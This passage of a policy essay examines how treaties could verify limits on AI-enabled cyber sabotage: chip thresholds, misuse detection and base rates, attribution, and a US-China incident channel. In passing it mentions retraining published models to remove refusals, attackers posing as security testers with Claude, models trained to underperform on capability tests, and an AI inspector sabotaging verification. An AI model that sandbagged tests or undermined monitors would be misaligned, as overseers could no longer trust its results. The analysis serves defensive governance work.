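Several of these controls work only because the developer stands between the model and its users. Publishing the model removes them all at once.

| Control | What remains after publication |
|---|---|
| Security of the model file | Nothing for that model |
| Rules on open-weight release | They can still stop stronger models |
| Restricted access and refusals | Almost nothing, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing |
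| Know-your-customer checks | They still cover attackers who rent chips |
| Misuse reporting | Victims can still report attacks, but the developer no longer sees requests |
| Screening of DNA orders | It works as before |

Assuming that the controls fail independently makes them look stronger together than they are. If security, restricted access and misuse reporting each stopped 80 per cent of attackers and failed independently, fewer than one attacker in a hundred would get past all three. But after a model is published, every attacker gets past all three, because none of them applies to a downloaded copy.

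Open-weight models from developers other than the leading companies catch up with the best models at hacking within months. Restricting the best models therefore delays small groups only briefly, unless every country with a capable developer also restricts the publication of model weights.

### Lowering the threshold to 16 chips

A government that can't control the model could try to control the hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has drafted a treaty that would bring quite small clusters of chips under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability. Sabotage is a secondary concern, but the draft gives a good idea of what inspecting small clusters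 would take.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training a new model | Less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an older model | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
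| Owning a cluster | More than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many and partly because of how long training would take. Working at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, so somebody with an undeclared but legal cluster could train a small model quickly but would need years to train a banned one.

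Smaller clusters would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Satellites help little at the smaller sizes, so governments would rely on sales records, inspections, undercover operations and monitoring of the black market. The draft allows ten days to find every cluster of more than 1,000 chips, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest.

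Unrecorded chips would make this even harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for nearly 6,000 clusters of 17 chips, each just over the limit.

They acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring, but they think uncontrolled AI would carry a greater risk of authoritarianism. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

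The draft would also ban research that makes advanced AI more efficient. The number of operations needed to train a model of given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and the limit would have to keep shrinking until it covered ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues propose the ban because they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and believe it would be morally wrong to try. They would verify it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

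For sabotage, the main weakness is that the thresholds mostly govern training. A cluster of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with some room to spare. A small group could run such a model on undeclared chips without breaking the cluster limit. It could also spend a week training the model to hack better, using fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would need no approval.

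Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that developers have already published. They want to halt development before anyone builds a model whose use would be catastrophic, because controlling use would require more invasive measures. Criminals already use existing models to steal data from many organisations, so a halt would come too late to prevent such attacks. It could still keep later models from making small groups more capable.

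Some countries might also refuse to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could manage without them if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. These controls could plausibly prevent the training of a new leading model, which needs many chips, but they are much less likely to stop a group from running a downloaded model on a few chips already in the country.

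### A million customers and ten attackers

Any system that looks for small groups planning attacks has to pick them out from a huge number of innocent people. Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 customers, ten of whom are planning attacks, and its detector flags 99 per cent of attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about ten attackers and 1,000 innocent customers, so roughly one in a hundred flagged customers would be planning an attack.

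The problem is the base rate, the share of customers who are attackers to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of attackers the detector flags and *f* the share of innocent customers it flags, the chance that a flagged customer is an attacker is

*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is only 0.00001, so a detector that caught every attacker would be hardly any better. Reducing false alarms helps much more.

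| False alarm rate | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flagged customers who are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does about the customers it flags. If a reviewer spent two hours on each one, the whole list would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. A large company could staff that. Closing a thousand innocent people's accounts or giving their names to the police would be much worse. If the company ran the check every month and wrongly flagged different people each time, it would flag about 12,000 innocent customers a year.

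If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would clear all but about one of the innocent customers and still catch nearly all the attackers. But the mistakes would be related, because people whose job is to test a company's security would resemble attackers on both checks. The false alarms would fall most heavily on the people who find and repair flaws.

The 99 per cent figure is also generous. Attackers can divide their work among several accounts or claim to be testing a system's defences, as the Chinese spies did with Claude. And the detector doesn't cover people who run their own models.

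Inspectors checking a treaty between two governments hardly face this problem, because they have only two parties to watch and can reasonably suspect both.

### Privacy and the vulnerable world

An AI company has to examine its customers' questions to find attackers among them, including questions about medical worries, legal troubles and trade secrets. Many people may accept automatic checks by a company they chose to use but object if a government can see the results. To find attackers who run models on private computers, a government would have to go further and monitor the computers themselves.

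A government could use the same system against journalists or political opponents. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, for example, are private saboteurs who disrupted their country's railways after the invasion of Ukraine. If an agreement obliged every state to stop private sabotage, Lukashenko's government could ask other countries to help identify the group's members. The agreement would need exceptions for political cases, but real criminals and their protectors would try to use those exceptions too.

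The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case for more surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would build one and use it even if that were illegal. The police would have to stop them while they were still preparing, because punishing them afterwards wouldn't save the cities they had bombed.

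Bostrom argues that stopping small groups could require watching almost everyone almost all the time. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which people wear devices with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour to a human officer. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant. His argument applies only if a technology lets individuals cause mass destruction, in which case a society unable to stop them in advance would probably be devastated.

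Bostrom's argument is persuasive for weapons with which one person could kill millions, but weaker for AI-enabled sabotage as we know it. Even the trillion-dollar payments attack that Lloyd's modelled would leave a functioning country able to investigate and rebuild. Biological weapons come closer to Bostrom's example. A system that watched eight billion people with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would also flag eight million innocent people. Questioning them all might be justified to prevent the end of civilisation, but not to prevent another attack like NotPetya.

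### Protecting the targets instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put more effort into limiting the damage from misuse than into restricting access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping powerful AI from spreading would require ever stricter controls as it became cheaper to build, and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one failure could harm many people.

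Narayanan and Kapoor add that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. They would therefore put defences where the attack arrives, for example in email filters that catch phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

This approach avoids some of the hardest problems in verification. An inspector can check whether a water company has installed its updates, separated its control systems from its office network and kept working backups, without knowing who might attack, reading anyone's private requests or accusing an innocent customer. The same precautions work against states, gangs, angry employees and, to some extent, accidents. The manual controls that Ukraine's power companies fell back on in 2015 would have worked whoever the attacker was.

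The work is expensive because there are so many targets. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If protecting each one cost $100,000, an illustrative figure, the total would be $5 billion, or half of what NotPetya cost. That might well be good value for the country, but a small utility would see little of the benefit and doesn't have $100,000 to spare, so somebody else would probably have to pay.

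Scher and colleagues reply that defence won't always be enough. They suggest that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker permanently. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might with computer networks, AI could probably attack some infrastructure before anyone had repaired it.

The point about timing is convincing, given how slowly suppliers and operators repair industrial systems. But it supports delaying attackers' access during repairs, and the delay is worth little if nobody makes them. Restricted release can both delay attackers and help with repairs, because a developer can give a new model to the companies that maintain widely used software before selling it to everyone else. Old equipment whose supplier has gone out of business wouldn't benefit, since nobody would write the fix. Its owners would have to replace it, disconnect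 it or add a mechanical safeguard, and an inspector could see whether they had.

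## Designing for a growing set of attackers and for doubt about who attacked

If states become able to carry out sophisticated AI-enabled sabotage first and private groups follow a few years later, an agreement would start with two or three governments to watch and end with a much larger and less visible set of attackers. Its drafters wouldn't know when the change would come. They might not notice it, because a private group's attack could look just like a state's.

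### What a period of exclusivity is good for

While only a few governments have the capability, they can agree on limits without persuading dozens of others, and a victim has few suspects. But this period may be too short to develop the more ambitious verification designs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most of the methods they reviewed for MIRI would need years of research, but that others could start at once if governments let inspectors in to count chips and install cameras. They argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If the period is short, crude inspections now are therefore a better choice than discreet devices later, even though they expose more secrets.

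The period could end early if someone stole a leading model, so good security gives governments more time for everything else. But good security conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that rivals can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this kind of deterrence requires security strong enough to keep models from private groups but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt the work. On RAND's scale, a company would have to keep out an OC3 operation and let in an OC5 one. This strange standard gets harder to meet as AI makes private groups more capable. An agreement with inspections avoids the conflict because inspectors don't need to break in.

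Of the ways to use the period when only states can carry out such attacks, repairing weak targets is the one that keeps most of its value afterwards, because it helps against any attacker. The work should probably start with industrial equipment, which takes longest to fix. On the illustrative timetable for highly autonomous agents, organised criminals might follow the first states within one to three years. For simpler operations, the states-only period may be over, since criminals already use the same commercial models as state spies to steal data.

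### A fixed limit gets weaker every year

A compute threshold loses force as developers learn to do more with less computation. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the model its authors fear would take 10<sup>25</sup> when they sign. The limit protects them for

log *m* ÷ log *g* years,

where *m* is the computation the feared model needs at signing divided by the limit, and *g* is the yearly improvement in efficiency. Here *m* is 10. If *g* is 3, roughly the recent rate, a developer could train the feared model legally after about two years. Setting the limit ten times lower would double the protection to about four years, but it would also restrict much more harmless work.

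Even a limit that kept pace with training efficiency would miss some improvements. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

Limits on data centre size also become less effective over time. A developer who needs 100,000 H100 chips could split them among 20 distant sites of 5,000 each and connect the sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 per cent. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years each site would need only about 1.5 megawatts for the same computation.

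One countermeasure is to restrict the data links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an external link too slow for joint training with other groups, though fast enough to send out a model's answers. This would hinder covert training but do little to stop someone running an existing hacking agent.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. They also expect that inspectors will have to watch more sites, and smaller ones, over time. An agreement designed only for states would therefore become more intrusive even if no private group ever became dangerous.

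### Ways to revise the limit

The simplest method is a scheduled review, in which the parties meet every year and choose a new number. They can use new evidence and correct mistakes, but a party that benefits from the old number can refuse to change it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, avoids this by letting a two-thirds majority tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers, which binds every party without a new ratification. That wouldn't work between the United States and China, because neither would accept being outvoted.

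Reviews can also be slow. After a poisoning in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used a simplified procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to its lists. The change took effect 27 months after the poisoning. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer needs only about a twelfth of the original computation to train an equally capable model 27 months later.

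Writing automatic reductions into the agreement avoids the delay. The limit might fall to a third of its previous level every year unless both parties agreed otherwise. Compared with a fixed limit, this would shift the burden of persuasion from the government that wants a tighter limit to the one that wants a looser limit.

The formula may be wrong. If it assumes threefold progress a year and the true rate is fivefold, after three years the limit will have fallen by a factor of 27 when it should have fallen by a factor of 125, so it will be 4.6 times too high. If the true rate is twofold, the limit will be 3.4 times stricter than intended after three years. The true rate is also hard to measure.

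The parties could instead tie the limit to tested capability, for example by lowering it when a model trained below it completes an agreed practice attack. This measures what they care about, but tests become too easy as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's longest hacking tasks are already too short to find the limits of the best models. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test. The verifier would have to confirm that the model it tested was the one in use, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to allow this without exposing secrets when the adversary is a state.

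If the first model to pass the test is open-weight, the parties can't recall it. A trigger based on the best closed models would come earlier. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, as they have recently, the parties would have that long to act, which is enough time for an emergency restriction but probably not for a new treaty.

The best design seems to combine a limit that falls automatically, an annual review that corrects the rate, and temporary restrictions that are triggered by test results and lapse unless the parties renew them. Daley wants short, revisable cycles for developing the monitoring equipment, and the limits should be revised in short cycles for the same reason. The political drawback is that each revision gives opponents another chance to demand proof that nobody can supply.

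### When skill no longer identifies the attacker

If only three governments could have carried out an attack and all were equally likely to have done it, each would have a one-in-three chance of being responsible. Add 30 private groups that are just as likely, and each government's chance falls to about 3 per cent. Real suspects are not equally likely, and an attack's timing and target usually reveal something about who did it. But investigators would still need much stronger evidence to accuse a particular government than if there were only three suspects.

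Victims made such mistakes long before AI agents existed. In February 1998, hackers broke into American military computers while the United States was considering air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, though nobody had tried to frame it. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

States have also disguised their attacks. In 2015 a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and claimed to support Islamic State, but French investigators came to suspect Russian hackers. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false traces pointing to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, as though criminals had released it. France says an Iranian unit hid behind supposedly independent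 activists in the French refrigeration attacks.

A private group could also pose as a state. It could reuse a state's leaked tools, write its notes in Russian and work Moscow office hours. AI makes the imitation easier, because an agent can follow another group's habits more consistently than a person can. A group that wanted two powers to fight would have good reason to disguise an attack on one as the work of the other, and Chan worries that a private group might disguise an attack this way.

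AI can also leave new evidence, such as a provider's records of what an attacker asked a model to do. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, investigators would have to depend on servers, payments, informants and intercepted messages instead. They may well find the culprit eventually, but a government in a crisis can't always wait. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes cases in which Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge the other government's role.

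### What doubt does to deterrence

A covert adversary complies only if exposure is likely enough and would hurt it enough. For a rule against sabotage, exposure means that someone notices the attack and investigators then identify the responsible government convincingly enough for others to act. Suppose victims notice 90 per cent of attacks and investigators identify the government behind 60 per cent of those, which makes the chance of exposure 54 per cent. If private groups become plausible suspects and investigators can identify the government behind only 20 per cent of the noticed attacks, the chance of exposure falls to 18 per cent. A government that would lose five times what it hoped to gain is deterred only when the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent, so it would be deterred in the first case but not in the second.

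Doubt about who attacked also harms governments that comply. An innocent government's denial sounds the same as a guilty one's, so a government may suffer retaliation for an attack it had nothing to do with. If it expects to be blamed anyway, it has less reason to comply.

This problem is much smaller for rules on development. An illicit training run in a declared data centre points to the owner, although the owner might blame a customer or an intruder. This is a good reason for two governments to build their agreement around chips and data centres, even if their concern is sabotage.

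### Groups that a state directs, supports or tolerates

Courts disagree about how much control a state must have over a private group for the group's attack to count as the state's own. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels and helped choose some of their targets. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007.

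Under the stricter test, a government could give a proxy an autonomous hacking agent, let it pick the targets, and perhaps avoid responsibility for each attack, though supplying the agent might still be illegal. A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards by endorsing it. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court held that the occupation became an act of Iran once its leaders had endorsed it.

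If a state merely tolerates a group, showing that it broke its duty to other states requires evidence of what its officials knew. A victim that retaliates also takes a legal risk, because otherwise illegal measures are excusable only against a state that was in fact responsible.

A treaty could reduce the need for evidence of who ordered an attack. It could make each government answerable for any hacking agent it supplies, whoever uses it. It could also require governments to investigate foreign complaints. Refusing would then be a breach, and the verifier wouldn't first have to prove who ordered the attack. A dishonest government could still fake an investigation, but it would risk contradicting evidence others already held.

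### Sharing information about attackers

In the Brookings exchange, Chan proposes that the United States and China tell each other about people who have tried to misuse AI models. They could share examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and possible suspects. Sharing this might reveal a group that used American models for one attack and Chinese models for the next. The two countries have already cooperated a little on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

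Qi Haotian suggests starting with narrow problems, such as intrusions into hospitals and financial systems, and with joint exercises based on imagined crises. Zheng Lefeng doubts that two countries are enough and wants any bilateral understanding to lead to rules at the United Nations.

The most important information will be the hardest to share. A prompt that reveals an attacking group may also reveal how the company detected it, and a government that secretly uses the group as a proxy could warn it. The two sides would probably find it easier to share information about extortion gangs that neither protects.

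### The channel announced in September 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Zheng says produced nothing substantive. The same year, Lawfare published an argument for setting up an AI hotline, partly to strengthen the habit of using hotlines at all. That habit seems weak, since China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

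At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical commitments from both governments, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls the plans confidence-building measures, or voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding. The plans include no verification or enforcement.

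The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed a direct channel for serious incidents among the aims of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, China announced closer cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. By late November there seems to have been no announcement that the channel was open.

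Bessent reported an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. It wasn't in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It may not cover sabotage, since a covert attack on a power company might not count as a major military operation. Experts' proposals in September included a more relevant measure, human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

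The governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who will answer. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends technically capable staff, agreed procedures, and equipment that keeps working in a crisis. Its examples include private groups stealing a leading model and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

Governments also need to learn of incidents before they can report them. No American federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require it either. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the job of overseeing them, and many of the best experts work at private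 institutes that can't demand access to the models.

Even a well-staffed channel can't make a denial believable. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, set up under a 1987 agreement between Washington and Moscow, as a possible model. The two countries later extended its use to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny responsibility.

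A government accused of sabotage would have to offer evidence, such as server logs, arrests or records from its data centres. Verification could help, because hashed records could show that its declared clusters weren't running the attack. But the records wouldn't cover a few undeclared chips in an office, so the accuser might reasonably remain suspicious.

### When attackers can break the verification system

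A verification system is also a target. Very few organisations can mount an OC5 operation today, but Scher and Thiergart argue that many more could if AI systems matched human experts. The strongest states would extend their lead, perhaps going from 1,000 skilled people to the equivalent of 100,000 AI workers at or above expert level. Verification equipment designed for today's attackers would probably fail against those states.

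Someone other than the prover could attack the monitors. For example, a private group that opposed an agreement could tamper with them to make an honest government appear to be cheating. The parties would then be unsure who had tampered with the monitors, as well as whether the government had broken the agreement.

Scher and Thiergart reply that AI can also strengthen verification. Automated researchers could improve tests of what a model can do, and the parties could update some mechanisms as attackers improved. An AI inspector might examine a rival's secret model and report only whether the model broke a rule, but both sides would have to trust the inspector. An AI with aims of its own might sabotage the system it was supposed to protect.

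This reply is more convincing for software than for hardware. Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate is that chips with built-in verification would take 3.7 years to displace older ones at the leading edge. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 700-fold in that time. This isn't a forecast, but it suggests that a security feature fixed in a chip could be badly out of date before it became common. Devices that inspectors can replace, and simple parts they can take apart, should age better.

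Scher and Thiergart don't claim these precautions would work against AI far beyond human ability. Such a system might break today's cryptography or find a way to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. They think designing for such a system now is probably futile.

### Choosing measures before the answer is known

Private attackers would add to the threat from states without replacing it, so audits of large data centres would keep some value whether or not sabotage stays limited to states. Controls aimed at small groups would be mostly wasted if only states could do serious damage. This is a reason to start with the audits, but the controls on small groups may have to be in place before the capability spreads.

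Governments can repair infrastructure and protect models without waiting for a treaty. These measures don't reveal whether a rival is secretly building a hacking agent, so they complement inspections but can't replace them. The table first lists measures that help whether or not sabotage stays limited to states, then two that depend on states being the only threat, and then four that help mainly if small groups are a threat too.

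| Measure | If only states are a threat | If small groups are a threat too |
|---|---|---|
| Securing unpublished models | Makes theft by rival states harder | Also keeps the models from criminals |
| Repairing critical systems and keeping manual controls | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, whoever attacks |
| Incident channel and joint investigations | Help explain accidents and attacks by proxies | Also help separate private attacks from state ones |
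| Regular tests of AI capability | Show when to lower limits on development | Also warn that private groups may soon catch up |
| Chip tracking and audits of large data centres | Provide the main check on compliance | Still cover large state programmes but miss small users |
| Threats to retaliate against the likeliest government | Can deter, because there are few suspects | May punish the wrong government and hardly worry a gang |
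| Two-country ban on sabotage with no duties concerning private groups | Covers the main suspects | Leaves out the new attackers |
| Rules on releasing open-weight models | Do little, because leading states have their own models | Delay private groups if every country with a capable developer joins |
| Customer checks and misuse reporting | Do little, because a capable state can use its own models and chips | Catch some attackers who use commercial services |
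| Duty to police private attackers | Matters mainly for proxies | Makes governments answer for groups they tolerate |
| Inspection of clusters just above 16 chips | Adds a lot of intrusion for little gain | Finds some small users but misses those below the limit |
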